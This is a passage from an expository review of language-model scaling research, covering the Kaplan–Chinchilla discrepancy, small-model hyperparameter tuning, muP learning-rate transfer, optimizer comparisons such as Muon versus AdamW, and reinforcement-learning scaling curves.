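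Developers followed the first rule. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. That is fewer than two tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. A wrong conclusion from small experiments therefore shaped some of the largest training runs of the next two years.

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) explains the error by reproducing it and then removing its causes. The study used more than 900 training runs across 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters. The table gives the exponent for parameters on one of its two datasets. For comparison, the 2020 paper reported a raw value of 0.88, adjusted to 0.73, and Hoffmann's value is about 0.5.

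| Set-up | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 paper's | 0.835 |
| Also counting the final layer's computation | 0.706 |
| Also shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.602 |
| Also fitting the learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.571 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each size instead, with no decay | 0.497 |

The final layer turns the model's internal signals into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Because this layer can be most of a tiny model but is only a small part of a large one, leaving it out understated computation by about 90% for the smallest models and 10% for the larger ones. The 2020 team gave every model the same warm-up, the opening phase of training in which the learning rate rises from near zero. It lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, so the small models had reached their best stopping point before it ended. The large batch size also left small models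 with only a few hundred updates each.

Hoffmann's team had suspected that learning-rate decay explained why their scaling exponent differed from Kaplan's, but the decay turned out to matter little. Porian's team got the exponent of about 0.5 with a constant learning rate.

Pearce and Song attribute most of the discrepancy to how the 2020 paper counted parameters. It left out the embeddings, the table of numbers that represents each token, which by their estimate make up half of a model with about 20 million total parameters. When they used the formula fitted to Hoffmann's data to simulate models of the sizes used in 2020, without counting embeddings, they obtained exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. The counting method therefore explains the adjusted figure of 0.73 well, but explaining the raw 0.88 also requires the warm-up and batch-size errors.

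These mistakes had such a large effect because a fixed number of missing parameters is a large share of a small model and a negligible share of a large one, which changes the slope of the fitted line. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) deliberately corrupted the parameter counts in Hoffmann's data to see what would change the result. Multiplying every count by the same factor left the exponents almost unchanged, but adding or subtracting the same number of parameters, up to about 40 million, produced values of α from 0.20 to 0.48.

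The same reasoning applies to tests of modifications. If a flaw lowers every model's performance by 2%, comparisons between sizes remain valid. But if it mainly hurts the smallest models, it will look like a trend with scale, and a modification that happens to fix it will seem to help less as models get larger.

### Hundreds of settings for each small model

Experiences like these led many researchers to distrust scaling laws from models below about 100 million parameters. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that the laws hold at those sizes but poor tuning hides them. The team, from Meta and New York University, trained models of seven sizes, each double the last, from 4 million to 268 million parameters. They fitted the loss formula to the four smallest sizes, up to 34 million, used the next two to decide on their method, and kept the largest for the final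 test. By the 6ND rule, a run at 268 million takes 64 times as much computation as one at 34 million.

At each size they ran a random search over seven hyperparameters, including the learning rate, the batch size and the weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights during training). There were more than 800 configurations at each of the four smallest sizes and 64 at the largest. To find out how much searching a law requires, they refitted it with fewer configurations:

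- With 4 configurations per size, no law was visible.
- With 16, the losses were still too scattered for a reliable fit.
- With 64, the law was clear but predicted the larger models poorly.
- With 256, it predicted them accurately.

Nothing else in the method mattered as much. Six different ways of counting parameters all gave a reasonable law. Lourie's team asked how well the law predicts loss, while Pearce and Song addressed the dispute over the 2020 paper, which was about how to split a compute budget. The two findings therefore only seem to contradict each other. Decaying the learning rate cut the law's squared error on the test models by 98%, but a rough law was visible without it.

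Small models need so much searching because few configurations work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best pretraining loss, which is measured here per character rather than per token. At 134 million parameters, 28.1% did. Four random tries would therefore all miss that range about 72% of the time at the smaller size and 27% at the larger.

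Lourie and colleagues describe the change as a fall in the effective number of hyperparameters, γ, which counts the independent directions in which changing the settings affects the loss near the optimum. If chance variation between runs is negligible, the gap between the best of M random tries and the true optimum shrinks as M^(−2/γ). In their worked example, matching the quality reached by 100 tries with γ = 2 takes about 14 tries with γ = 1 and about 860 with γ = 3. In their models, γ gradually fell towards 1 as size increased.

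The figure of 256 depends on the width of the search. Learning rates in this study ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1, and a team starting from known good settings could search a narrower region with fewer runs. But 0.1 bits per character is a loose definition of near-optimal. At roughly four characters per token, it equals about 0.28 in pretraining loss, while Softpick and QK-Norm beat Tencent's baseline by about 0.01. Larger models are easier to tune well enough to see a scaling law, but comparing two good modifications takes much finer tuning.

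The law's own error raises the same difficulty. At 268 million parameters, the typical error was about 0.0045 bits per character, or 0.012 in pretraining loss by the same conversion. That is excellent accuracy for forecasting a model's loss, but the error is about as large as the differences researchers look for when they test modifications. Some of it may cancel when they fit two methods in the same way and subtract one prediction from the other.

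All this tuning is feasible because the models are small. If tokens grow in step with parameters, training a billion-parameter model once uses as much compute as training a 34-million-parameter model 1,024 times or a 4-million-parameter model 65,536 times.

### Pre-norm, post-norm and the limits of extrapolation

Lourie and colleagues tested their approach on the choice between pre-norm and post-norm, the two positions for normalization described in the previous section. They compared the two at 4 million, 34 million and 134 million parameters, using 128 pre-norm configurations at each size. Post-norm was harder to tune, so they used about 512 configurations for it at the two smaller sizes and 128 at the largest.

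They checked four things before comparing the fitted laws. First, the search had come close to the optimum for both designs, though post-norm needed more runs. Second, tuning clearly became easier with size for pre-norm, while many post-norm runs continued to cluster at a worse loss. Third, models with equal loss had similar accuracy on a few simple tasks, whichever design they used. Fourth, the law fitted to the two smaller sizes predicted the loss at the third size very well for pre-norm but only reasonably well for post-norm.

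Pre-norm scaled better over the sizes tested. The prediction for larger sizes depends on what we assume about the irreducible loss, E. Pre-norm stays ahead if both designs have the same E, but if each has its own, the fitted curves cross and post-norm eventually reaches a lower loss. The team chose pre-norm, partly because a design that nobody can tune is worse in practice even if its best possible loss is lower.

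Researchers had settled on pre-norm years earlier, so the team knew which answer to expect. A stronger test would apply the method to a choice whose outcome at large scale is still unknown. Even so, the experiment correctly identified post-norm's weakness, its sensitivity to settings, using about as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs.

The uncertainty about E is also the main limit on their approach. When the team fitted the law to several independent samples of 128 runs each, the curves agreed near the data but gave widely different values of E. At a large enough scale the other two terms are tiny, so a comparison of two extrapolated laws depends almost entirely on their values of E, which are poorly known.

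Errors would grow even if E were known. The reducible loss is then a straight line on logarithmic axes, and a forecast from that line is a weighted sum of the measurements. For four sizes, each double the last, the forecast one doubling further on is

ŷ = −½ y₁ + 0 y₂ + ½ y₃ + 1 y₄

where y₁ to y₄ are the logarithms of the measured losses, from the smallest size to the largest. An error at the fourth size passes straight into the forecast, and an error at the first passes in at half strength with the opposite sign. The weights increase with distance. Grok 4's computation is between 15 and 16 doublings of model size beyond the 34-million-parameter runs, and at that distance the weight on y₄ is over 5. A 1% error in the fourth measurement would become an error of more than 5% in reducible loss. With a scaling exponent of 0.15, that is worth about 1.4 times the computation, enough to create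 or hide a respectable gain.

Lourie and colleagues therefore advise against simply choosing the method with the lowest extrapolated loss. They recommend looking at whether a method is hard to tune, whether tuning gets easier with size, and how its curve behaves close to the data. This is sensible, but it makes the result of a small experiment partly a matter of judgment.

### Carrying the learning rate over to a wider model

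A developer who has chosen a method still needs a learning rate for the large model. The best rate depends partly on width, the number of values a layer uses to represent each token. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) reports one experiment in which the best rate for a simple network changed about tenfold between widths of 256 and 8,192. The best rate for the narrowest network gave very poor results on the widest.

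Their remedy is maximal update parametrization, or muP. The reasoning starts from the fact that each output of a layer is a weighted sum of d inputs.

At the start of training the weights are random, so the positive and negative products largely cancel, and their sum grows only as the square root of d. Initial weights of typical size 1/√d therefore keep the output about the same size at any width.

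Training removes this cancellation. An update pushes the weights in a direction related to the inputs, so the changes tend to add up. Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based, also rescales each update so that every weight moves by roughly the learning rate η, however large or small its gradient. With inputs of typical size 1, the result is

change in output ≈ d × η

If the width doubles and η stays the same, each step changes the output twice as much, and at some width training becomes unstable. The muP condition, in the simplified form that Qiu and colleagues use, is that every layer's output should change by a constant amount per step, whatever the width. That requires d × η to stay constant:

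η = η_base × (d_base / d)

A learning rate tuned at width 256 must therefore be divided by 16 at width 4,096.

This rule is for the hidden layers. The embeddings keep their original learning rate because looking up a token's row of numbers involves no sum over the width. Lowering the rate everywhere would keep the hidden layers stable, but the embeddings of a wide model would barely learn. The full recipe also starts the output layer with smaller weights. It divides attention scores by the width of each attention head instead of its square root, because the vectors that attention compares become correlated during training.

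In their largest test, Yang and colleagues tuned a 40-million-parameter model and copied its settings to a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. Tuning took 7% as much compute as the final training run. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a model retrained on OpenAI's original settings, and its scores were comparable to those of the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3. The paper reports two flaws in this comparison. The retrained model used a different kind of position encoding by mistake, and the muP model ran at higher numerical precision because it kept diverging at lower precision. These flaws may account for some of the 0.05 difference in loss. Smaller tests on translation and on BERT, an earlier language model, provide more convincing evidence. In those tests, settings copied without muP made training diverge, while settings copied with it matched or beat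 the published ones.

The original theory covers width. In experiments, transfer to deeper models worked only with pre-norm. The paper lists weight decay among the hyperparameters that do not transfer.

Weight decay has turned out to matter more than that suggests. Kosson and colleagues measured Llama-style models during training and found that muP's central assumption holds only at first. The assumption is that updates align with a layer's inputs much better than the existing weights do, by a factor that grows as √d. The measured factor soon fell to about 1 at every width. From then on, wide and narrow models need updates of the same size relative to their weights, but muP's smaller learning rate makes the wide model's updates too small.

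The usual form of AdamW shrinks each weight by a factor of 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight-decay setting. This shrinkage eventually balances the weights' growth, and the size of each update relative to the weights is then proportional to √(ηλ). When a model becomes 16 times wider, muP divides η by 16, which makes relative updates four times smaller if λ stays the same. Raising λ 16-fold, an approach called independent weight decay, keeps ηλ and the relative updates unchanged. The best learning rate transferred well to a model of 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens with independent weight decay, but not when λ stayed the same.

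Kosson and colleagues conclude that muP mostly works as an extra warm-up, limiting the wide model's updates early in training until weight decay takes over. They could get most of its benefit with a stronger warm-up instead. Developers had adopted variants of muP before anyone worked this out. Meta used an in-house technique called MetaP for Llama 4, and configuration files suggest that xAI used muP for Grok-2. The rule can thus work for reasons other than the published ones, so relying on it far outside the tested range is risky. It could also work in a short experiment but fail in a long run, because its underlying assumption holds only at the start of training.

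Poor hyperparameter transfer is probably one reason studies disagree about whether the gains from new optimizers last at larger scale. Lourie and colleagues are less concerned about transfer because they found that larger models tolerate a wider range of settings. But their results also show that the best settings change with model size, since a model of the loss that allowed for this change predicted the 268-million-parameter runs better than one that held the best settings fixed. They also did not test models near the size at which a developer gets only one attempt at a training run.

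### Provoking instability in small models

Divergence is the most expensive failure to discover late, and a loss curve fitted to stable small runs does not predict it. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman and colleagues (2023) found a way to look for it early by training small models at unusually high learning rates. These models showed two problems that other teams had seen only in large models. In the first, attention scores grow until each token attends almost entirely to a single other token. In the second, the raw scores that the model converts into output probabilities drift far from their normal range. The remedies that worked in large models, such as QK-Norm for the first problem, also worked in the small ones.

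Researchers testing a modification could therefore use a little extra compute to train the modified model and the baseline over a range of learning rates and compare where each breaks down. A modification that beats the baseline at the usual rate but fails at slightly higher rates is a poor candidate for scaling up. This test might have revealed such a weakness in Tencent's version of HybridNorm at 1.2 billion parameters, before it diverged at 3 billion. However, the method has been shown to work only on problems that researchers had already seen in large models. Failures caused by something that small models lack, such as great depth, may not appear in them at any learning rate.

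### Does a lower loss mean a more capable model?

The methods described so far predict loss, but developers also want to predict ability. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), an earlier paper by Lourie, Cho and a third researcher, found that as few as 39% of tasks improved with scale in a regular way. On the others, accuracy could stay flat and then jump, get worse as models grew, or fall and then recover. A formula fitted to small models' scores on such a task is of little use for predicting a large model's score.

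*LLMs on the Line* (2025), by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, found that models trained on the same data to the same loss had about the same abilities, even when they differed in size, hyperparameters, architecture or tokenizer. This makes the problem less serious for testing modifications. The curve linking loss to accuracy on a task may have any shape, but if all models trained on that data follow the same curve, a modification that reaches a given loss with less computation also reaches the matching abilities with less. A researcher can then compare two architectures by loss without knowing what either will be able to do.

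Lourie and colleagues rely on this, and their own models fit the pattern on six multiple-choice tests, but those models are small and the tests are simple. Tencent's Sigmoid Attention appears to be an exception, although a mismatch in sequence length may have caused its low scores. A few downstream tests are therefore worth running even when the loss looks fine.

The regularity fails when the data changes. A model trained on encyclopedias and one trained on computer code can have the same loss on some held-out text and very different skills, so researchers who compare datasets have to look at task scores directly. DataDecide (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), used models trained on 25 text datasets to test how well small models' task scores predict which dataset is better for a larger model. Ranking the datasets by the scores of 150-million-parameter models identified the better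 of two for a 1-billion-parameter model in about 80% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the eight scaling-law methods it tested gave better decisions for the same computation, so training on each dataset at one small size was as good a guide as fitting a curve through several sizes. An error rate of about 20% is still high for a developer who makes many such choices in a row, and the 1-billion-parameter target is itself tiny by frontier standards.

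The relation between loss and capability became a policy matter in late 2026. OpenAI proposed limits on how capable AI systems may become and suggested measuring capability by perplexity, following an idea from its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. He added that companies could easily game a perplexity limit and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The three Claude Sonnet models mentioned earlier support the first objection, since their capability scores rose while their pretraining loss stayed nearly the same.

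Kaplan's objections matter less inside a single laboratory. A team testing a new architecture can hold the data and the later training stages fixed, and it has no reason to game its own measurement. It can then reasonably use loss to choose between two versions of a model. Loss is much less suitable for comparing models from different companies, which differ in their data and in how much reinforcement learning they use.

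## Training methods tested at several sizes: optimizers and reinforcement learning

Several teams have compared the same new optimizers with AdamW on models of similar size, and they disagree about whether the gains last as models grow. Much of the disagreement stems from differences in how carefully each team tuned AdamW and how it carried settings over to larger models. Early gains may also be misleading in reinforcement learning, where some recipes improve a model quickly at first but plateau sooner than others.

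### What the optimizers do

After each batch, the training program computes a gradient, which records how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. AdamW keeps two running averages for every parameter, m for the gradient and v for its square, and updates the parameter w as follows:

w ← w − η m / (√v + ε) − ηλw

As before, η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay, while ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v is the rescaling described earlier, and it gives every parameter a step roughly equal to the learning rate.

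AdamW handles each parameter on its own, although most parameters are entries in large matrices. Matrix-based optimizers use that structure. A matrix of averaged gradients is a sum of separate directions, each with a strength called its singular value, and usually a few directions are much stronger than the rest. Muon, now the most widely used of these optimizers, sets all the strengths to roughly 1, so that weak directions count as much as strong ones. Since the exact calculation is slow, Muon applies a short polynomial several times, and each pass pushes the strengths closer to 1. Magakyan, Parrilo and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon*, give this example:

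p(x) = 2x − 1.5x³ + 0.5x⁵

Shampoo, an older method, multiplies the gradient by two matrices that summarize how the gradient's rows and columns have varied together. SOAP runs Adam in the coordinates those matrices define. In practice, Muon trains only the hidden-layer matrices, and AdamW still trains the embeddings and the output layer.

### How a twofold speedup became 10%

Inventors of new optimizers have claimed large gains over AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) lists claimed speedups of 1.4 times for SOAP, 2 times for Muon and several others, and 3 times for Dion. These speedups are compute-equivalent gains, measured by how many times as much text AdamW needs to bring the same model to the same loss.

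The Stanford team, which released its results in 2025 and revised them in October 2026, suspected that many of the claims relied on poorly tuned baselines. One widely copied baseline trains a model of about 100 million parameters with settings from GPT-3. Changing only its learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast, which matched the gains claimed for most of the new optimizers. Using the same settings for every optimizer also makes the comparison unfair. Lion, a close relative of AdamW, worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with about 0.1 for AdamW.

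To make a fairer comparison, they tuned eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models of 130 million, 300 million and 520 million parameters. They changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and stopped when no change did. For AdamW, this meant tuning eight hyperparameters. After the first rounds, they retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values changed with model size or training length. They then fitted a formula to those changes and used it to choose settings for three of the optimizers at 1.2 billion parameters. Training lengths ranged from 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the optimum from the Chinchilla work, to eight times that.

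No optimizer reached a 1.5-times speedup. The matrix-based optimizers were consistently the fastest, with speedups of up to 1.4 times at 130 million parameters and about 1.3 times at the next two sizes. At 1.2 billion parameters the speedup was only about 1.1 times, and these optimizers no longer improved downstream scores. After 193 billion tokens, the AdamW model averaged 67.15% on ten tasks and the Muon model 66.98%. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that at 7 billion parameters Muon would end with a slightly higher loss than AdamW.

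These results are good evidence against the claims of a 2 times speedup, but the final drop to 1.1 times is harder to interpret. By the loss formula in the previous section, a 1.1 times speedup at this size and training length corresponds to a difference of only about 0.006 in loss. A tuning error that changed either optimizer's loss by 0.003 would move the estimate to about 1.05 or 1.15. The team checked its predicted settings with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, and they came within 0.003 of the best loss, but that search covered only AdamW. The speedups also leave out the optimizer's own computation, which can add up to 10% to each step even in a good implementation. An overhead of 10% would cancel almost all of a 1.1 times gain per token.

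For the matrix-based optimizers, the gain shrank as models got larger but grew with more training text per parameter. Muon did best in the shorter runs and SOAP in the longest. Developers now train large models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, so the two effects oppose each other at the frontier. Experiments on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters can't show which effect is stronger there.

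### Different batch sizes, different winners

At about the same time, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, ranked the methods differently. They trained about 2,900 models, using roughly 30,000 GPU-hours. On their largest ordinary model, with 720 million parameters, the best optimizer was AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower average of past gradients to AdamW. MARS, which is designed to reduce gradient noise, came second. Muon and SOAP did worse than both, and SOAP's lead over AdamW disappeared in long runs.

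Wen and colleagues attribute most of the conflict to batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with batches of about 16,000 and 131,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Smaller batches give noisier gradients, so they should favor methods that average out noise. Matrix-based methods should do better with larger batches, where the gradient is less noisy.

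This explanation is plausible for AdEMAMix, which Wen and colleagues did not test, but it doesn't fit MARS. In Semenov and colleagues' experiments, MARS did poorly with small batches and improved as they grew. It also came second at 720 million parameters, where the batch was a million tokens. For the 720-million-parameter results, Wen and colleagues point instead to tuning, since their own learning rates at a similar size were about four times higher and they tuned Muon's rate separately for different kinds of layers. Tuning can change the order of optimizers. When Semenov and colleagues trained a 583-million-parameter model, SOAP beat AdamW with settings common in public codebases but lost to it with settings closer to current practice.

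*The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (Dang, Wen and Malladi, 2026) later tested the effect of batch size directly by training a small model on 1.7 billion tokens with five optimizers, each retuned at every batch size. SOAP had the lowest loss with batches from 128,000 to 1 million tokens. At 2 million tokens, Shampoo came first and SOAP fell to third, with a loss 0.021 higher than Shampoo's. That gap is several times larger than the one between Muon and AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters.

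Dang and colleagues explain the reversal with a simplified model of the loss, in which some directions are steep and others nearly flat. An optimizer that speeds up progress in the flat directions also amplifies the noise there. Small batches make this noise more harmful but allow many updates, so a slower, steadier optimizer can do better. Large batches reduce the noise but allow far fewer updates, which favours the faster optimizer. They proved that, in this model, the ranking of two optimizers can change with batch size even when each uses its best possible settings.

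Developers of large models use batches of millions of tokens, so testing with small batches can lead them to pick the wrong optimizer even if model size makes no difference. Running the small model with large batches only partly solves the problem. At 2 million tokens per batch, the runs in this experiment had only about 800 updates, compared with about 13,000 at the smallest batch size. A frontier run combines large batches with very long training, and an experiment with little compute cannot reproduce both.

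### Does the idea fail to scale, or do the settings?

In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, the gain stayed near 1.4 in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but only when they scaled the settings correctly. They used the same model shapes as the Stanford team, who saw the gain fall from 1.4 to 1.1. They tuned each optimizer thoroughly only on the smallest model and used scaling rules to choose settings for the larger ones.

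Muon's learning rate in the hidden layers should stay the same as a model gets wider, unlike AdamW's, because Muon already fixes the strength of each update. Weight decay, in the form these researchers use, should be inversely proportional to width for both optimizers. When they applied AdamW's learning-rate rule to Muon, Muon's gain at 1.4 billion parameters dropped below 1.1.

A made-up example shows how wrong settings can imitate an idea that fails to scale. Suppose that a new optimizer has a true gain of 1.4 at every size, but its learning rate becomes too low by another factor of two each time the width doubles. The first factor of two costs 0.3% of the reducible loss, and the cost grows with the square of the number of doublings. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, a researcher would see the following:

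| Width, relative to the tuned model | Learning rate too low by a factor of | Cost in reducible loss | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0% | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.3% | 1.3 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.2% | 1.1 |
| 8 | 8 | 2.7% | 0.8 |

If the larger models are poorly tuned, a method can appear to help small models and harm large ones, and only retuning the larger models would reveal the mistake. Qiu and colleagues checked for this by halving and doubling the learning rate and weight decay of their larger models, which never helped. The Stanford team ran an equivalent check but did not include the Muon optimizer.

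It is therefore reasonable to suspect that mistuning caused the decline, but this is far from proven. Wen and colleagues fitted Muon's best learning rate at 12 combinations of model size and training length, rather than keeping it fixed or borrowing AdamW's rule. The experiments also differed in other ways. Qiu and colleagues used different text and trained every model on 20 tokens per parameter, with batches of only 120,000 tokens. Their study shows that the gain doesn't have to shrink over this range of sizes, but not why it shrank in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

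Researchers also still disagree about how to set Muon's learning rate, the setting that matters most, as a model widens. *On the Width Scaling of Neural Optimizers Under Matrix Operator Norms I* (2026) describes two rules. One leaves the learning rate unchanged, and the other, common in industry, lowers it in inverse proportion to the square root of the width. For a model 16 times wider, the two rules give learning rates that differ by a factor of four.

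Another way to avoid the problem is to make the optimizer less sensitive to it. The Hyperball method keeps the size of each weight matrix fixed, so those matrices don't need weight decay. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), ordinary Muon again gained only about 10% over AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, but Muon with Hyperball gained 20–30%, and its advantage grew with longer training. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with Muon and Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than the AdamW version. According to the loss formula, AdamW would need roughly twice as much text to close that gap, a surprisingly large advantage compared with the earlier 20–30%. The researchers chose the settings for both 8-billion-parameter runs by hand, so some of the advantage may come from a weak AdamW baseline.

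### A better constant or a better exponent?

Muon's gain stays constant with scale if Muon improves only the constant A in the scaling law, and grows if it also improves the exponent (see the first section). *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) found a better exponent for a stand-in for Muon in a simplified setting. The study trained only the last layer of a small artificial network, on data whose statistics roughly resemble those of language. The exponent for loss against model size was 0.163 with a stand-in for AdamW and 0.308 with the stand-in for Muon, so doubling the model's size cut the loss by about 11% with the AdamW stand-in and 19% with the Muon one.

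Their explanation is that ordinary methods learn the strong patterns in the data first and leave many weak ones unlearned, while Muon treats directions equally, which lets a larger model use its extra capacity. But the two stand-ins took 2,000 steps at every model size, so the slower one may simply have needed more steps on the larger models. Unlike a language model, the network also can't learn new internal features, and Ramani and Jain leave the test on real language models to others.

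Evidence from language models suggests that better optimizers mainly change the constant in the scaling law, not the exponent. In *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction*, Hägele, Hernández-Cano and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. The exponents were nearly the same, about 0.05, for AdamW, Muon and their own variant of Muon, which learns the size and direction of the weights separately. Muon's gain was 1.55 and the variant's was 2.01. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fitted a curve with one exponent for small models and another for large ones. The large-model exponents were all between about 0.029 and 0.030 across the optimizers it compared.

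Even a small difference between exponents can matter over a long extrapolation. By the formula for G in the first section, a difference between 0.029 and 0.030 would change the gain by a factor of about 1.6 over a millionfold increase in computation. Depending on the direction of the difference, that could turn a gain of 1.4 into 2.2 or into a loss. Ruling this out would require fits accurate to a fraction of a percent.

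They are probably much less accurate than that. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) reports that separate fits for each optimizer are numerically unstable, because different combinations of constants match the same data almost equally well. This also weakens the Stanford team's forecast for Muon at 7 billion parameters, which used separate fits. The paper instead gives all optimizers the same exponents and fits only a scaling factor for each one. The resulting curves are more stable and easier to compare, but they can't show whether an optimizer changes the exponent or only the constant, because the method assumes that the exponents are the same.

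Muon may also change more than the speed of training. *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) measured how many independent dimensions a model's internal signals occupy, and found that this number grew faster with model size under Muon than under AdamW. In the clearest comparison, the growth exponent was at least 0.80 for Muon at every learning rate tested and at most 0.44 for AdamW. If larger models trained with Muon make better use of their width, an advantage in loss that grows with model size would be less surprising, but the fits to loss do not yet show one.

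### A tuning gap with a small real gain inside it

*Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, November 2026), a small study, shows how tuning can reverse the apparent trend. It compared ordinary Muon with a variant, Muon with scaled weight decay, that weakens the weight decay as the learning rate falls during training. The study tested mixture-of-experts models with 1.9 million to 15 million active parameters, and all 81 training runs used a single inexpensive Nvidia T4 GPU.

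With the same settings for both methods, the variant's loss on the smallest model was 0.035 bits per byte of text lower than the baseline's, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.52. After Xin tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each method, the difference shrank to 0.0026 and the gain to 1.03. Most of the apparent improvement had come from a weight decay that was too strong for both methods but hurt the baseline more. The small remaining advantage appeared on all four random seeds.

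For the comparison across sizes, Xin used a simpler search that tuned only the product of the learning rate and weight decay, which gives a slightly larger gap for the smallest model:

| Active parameters | Gap with shared settings (bits per byte) | Gap after tuning | Share that survives tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 0.0350 | 0.0036 | 10% |
| 3.9 million | 0.0311 | 0.0040 | 13% |
| 15 million | 0.0241 | 0.0051 | 21% |

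The benefit appears to shrink with model size under the shared settings but to increase when both methods are tuned. The shared settings happened to suit the larger models better, so they hurt the baseline less at those sizes.

The growth after tuning is only suggestive, because it is 0.0015 bits per byte, about twice the variation between seeds, and the two larger sizes had one seed each. Some of the best settings at those sizes also lay outside the range Xin searched. When Xin predicted the best settings for the largest model from the two smaller ones, the prediction error worsened the result by 0.0014 bits per byte for the baseline and 0.0020 for the variant. Both amounts are a substantial fraction of the gap between baseline and variant, so a comparison at predicted settings would have been unreliable. Fifteen million active parameters is also tiny, even by the standards of the other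 optimizer studies.

### What adoption proves

Several developers have adopted Muon while the dispute continues. Magakyan and colleagues list Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with it, and Xin adds Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. These cases show that Muon can train very large models successfully, although Kimi K2's developers had to add a safeguard against instability. They also show that several teams with a lot of money at stake expected Muon to be at least as good as AdamW.

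Developers' adoption of Muon doesn't show how large the gain is. Measuring it at frontier scale would require training the same model twice, once with Muon and once with a well-tuned AdamW, and nobody has published such a pair of runs. According to Qiu and colleagues, the twofold figure often quoted for Muon comes from models of 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters. A developer may also choose Muon because it is easy to tune or stable in its own codebase, and teams that tried it and went back to AdamW have little reason to announce it.

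The version of Muon that works at large scale may also differ from the one used in small experiments. Muon repeatedly applies a polynomial to bring singular values close to 1, but it can't lift very small ones that far. After the usual five passes, a value that started below 0.003 is still below 0.1. Magakyan and colleagues tracked these singular values in models of 77 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found that they shrank as the models grew. The decline was mild in most layers but nearly proportional to model size in some late layers. If the trend continues, a model 100 times larger would have values about 3 times smaller in most layers and about 80 times smaller in the worst ones.

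Muon would then lose much of its effect in those late layers. In their tests, equalizing only the strongest tenth of the directions made training about 50% less efficient. More passes or a better polynomial would solve the problem, and DeepSeek-V4 uses ten passes. A developer who copied the small-scale version exactly might see the gain shrink and blame Muon itself, when the cause was a setting that developers had no reason to change in small experiments.

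### Reinforcement learning: fast starts and low ceilings

Researchers have run fewer controlled comparisons across scales for reinforcement learning, even though developers now spend heavily on this stage. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports the first large systematic study, which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips. Most experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters. It attempted each mathematics problem 16 times, and training rewarded the attempts that reached the correct answer. The researchers measured progress by the pass rate, the share of correct attempts, on 1,000 held-out problems.

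A pass rate can't exceed 100%, and it usually levels off well before that. The team therefore fitted an S-shaped curve instead of a power law:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate before training and C is the computation spent. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches, C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its total improvement, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A modification can raise the ceiling or just help the model approach it sooner.

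A recipe with a low ceiling can lead for a long time. Suppose two recipes start at a pass rate of 0.30. One has a ceiling of 0.52, a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours and a steepness of 2, and the other has a ceiling of 0.61, a midpoint of 2,500 GPU-hours and a steepness of 1.5. After 1,000 GPU-hours, the low-ceiling recipe leads 0.41 to 0.36. They are level at about 4,000, and by 16,000 the high-ceiling recipe leads 0.59 to 0.52. By then the compute-equivalent gain has no finite value, because no amount of compute would bring the low-ceiling recipe to 0.59.

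Khatri and colleagues found this pattern in real training runs. Small batches looked better early on but levelled off lower than large ones. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised its final pass rate. They also compared their recipe, ScaleRL, with recipes based on those of DeepSeek, Qwen, Magistral and MiniMax. ScaleRL had the highest fitted ceiling, 0.61. Some differences between the recipes became clear only with longer training.

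The researchers choose a recipe by fitting a curve to the first part of each run and comparing the predicted ceilings. They tested individual changes for about 4,000 GPU-hours each. Then they combined the best ones and removed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, using the first half of each run to predict the second. In the largest test, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the pass rate at 100,000. Across three repeated runs, the margin of error for the ceiling was about 0.02, so smaller differences between recipes mean little.

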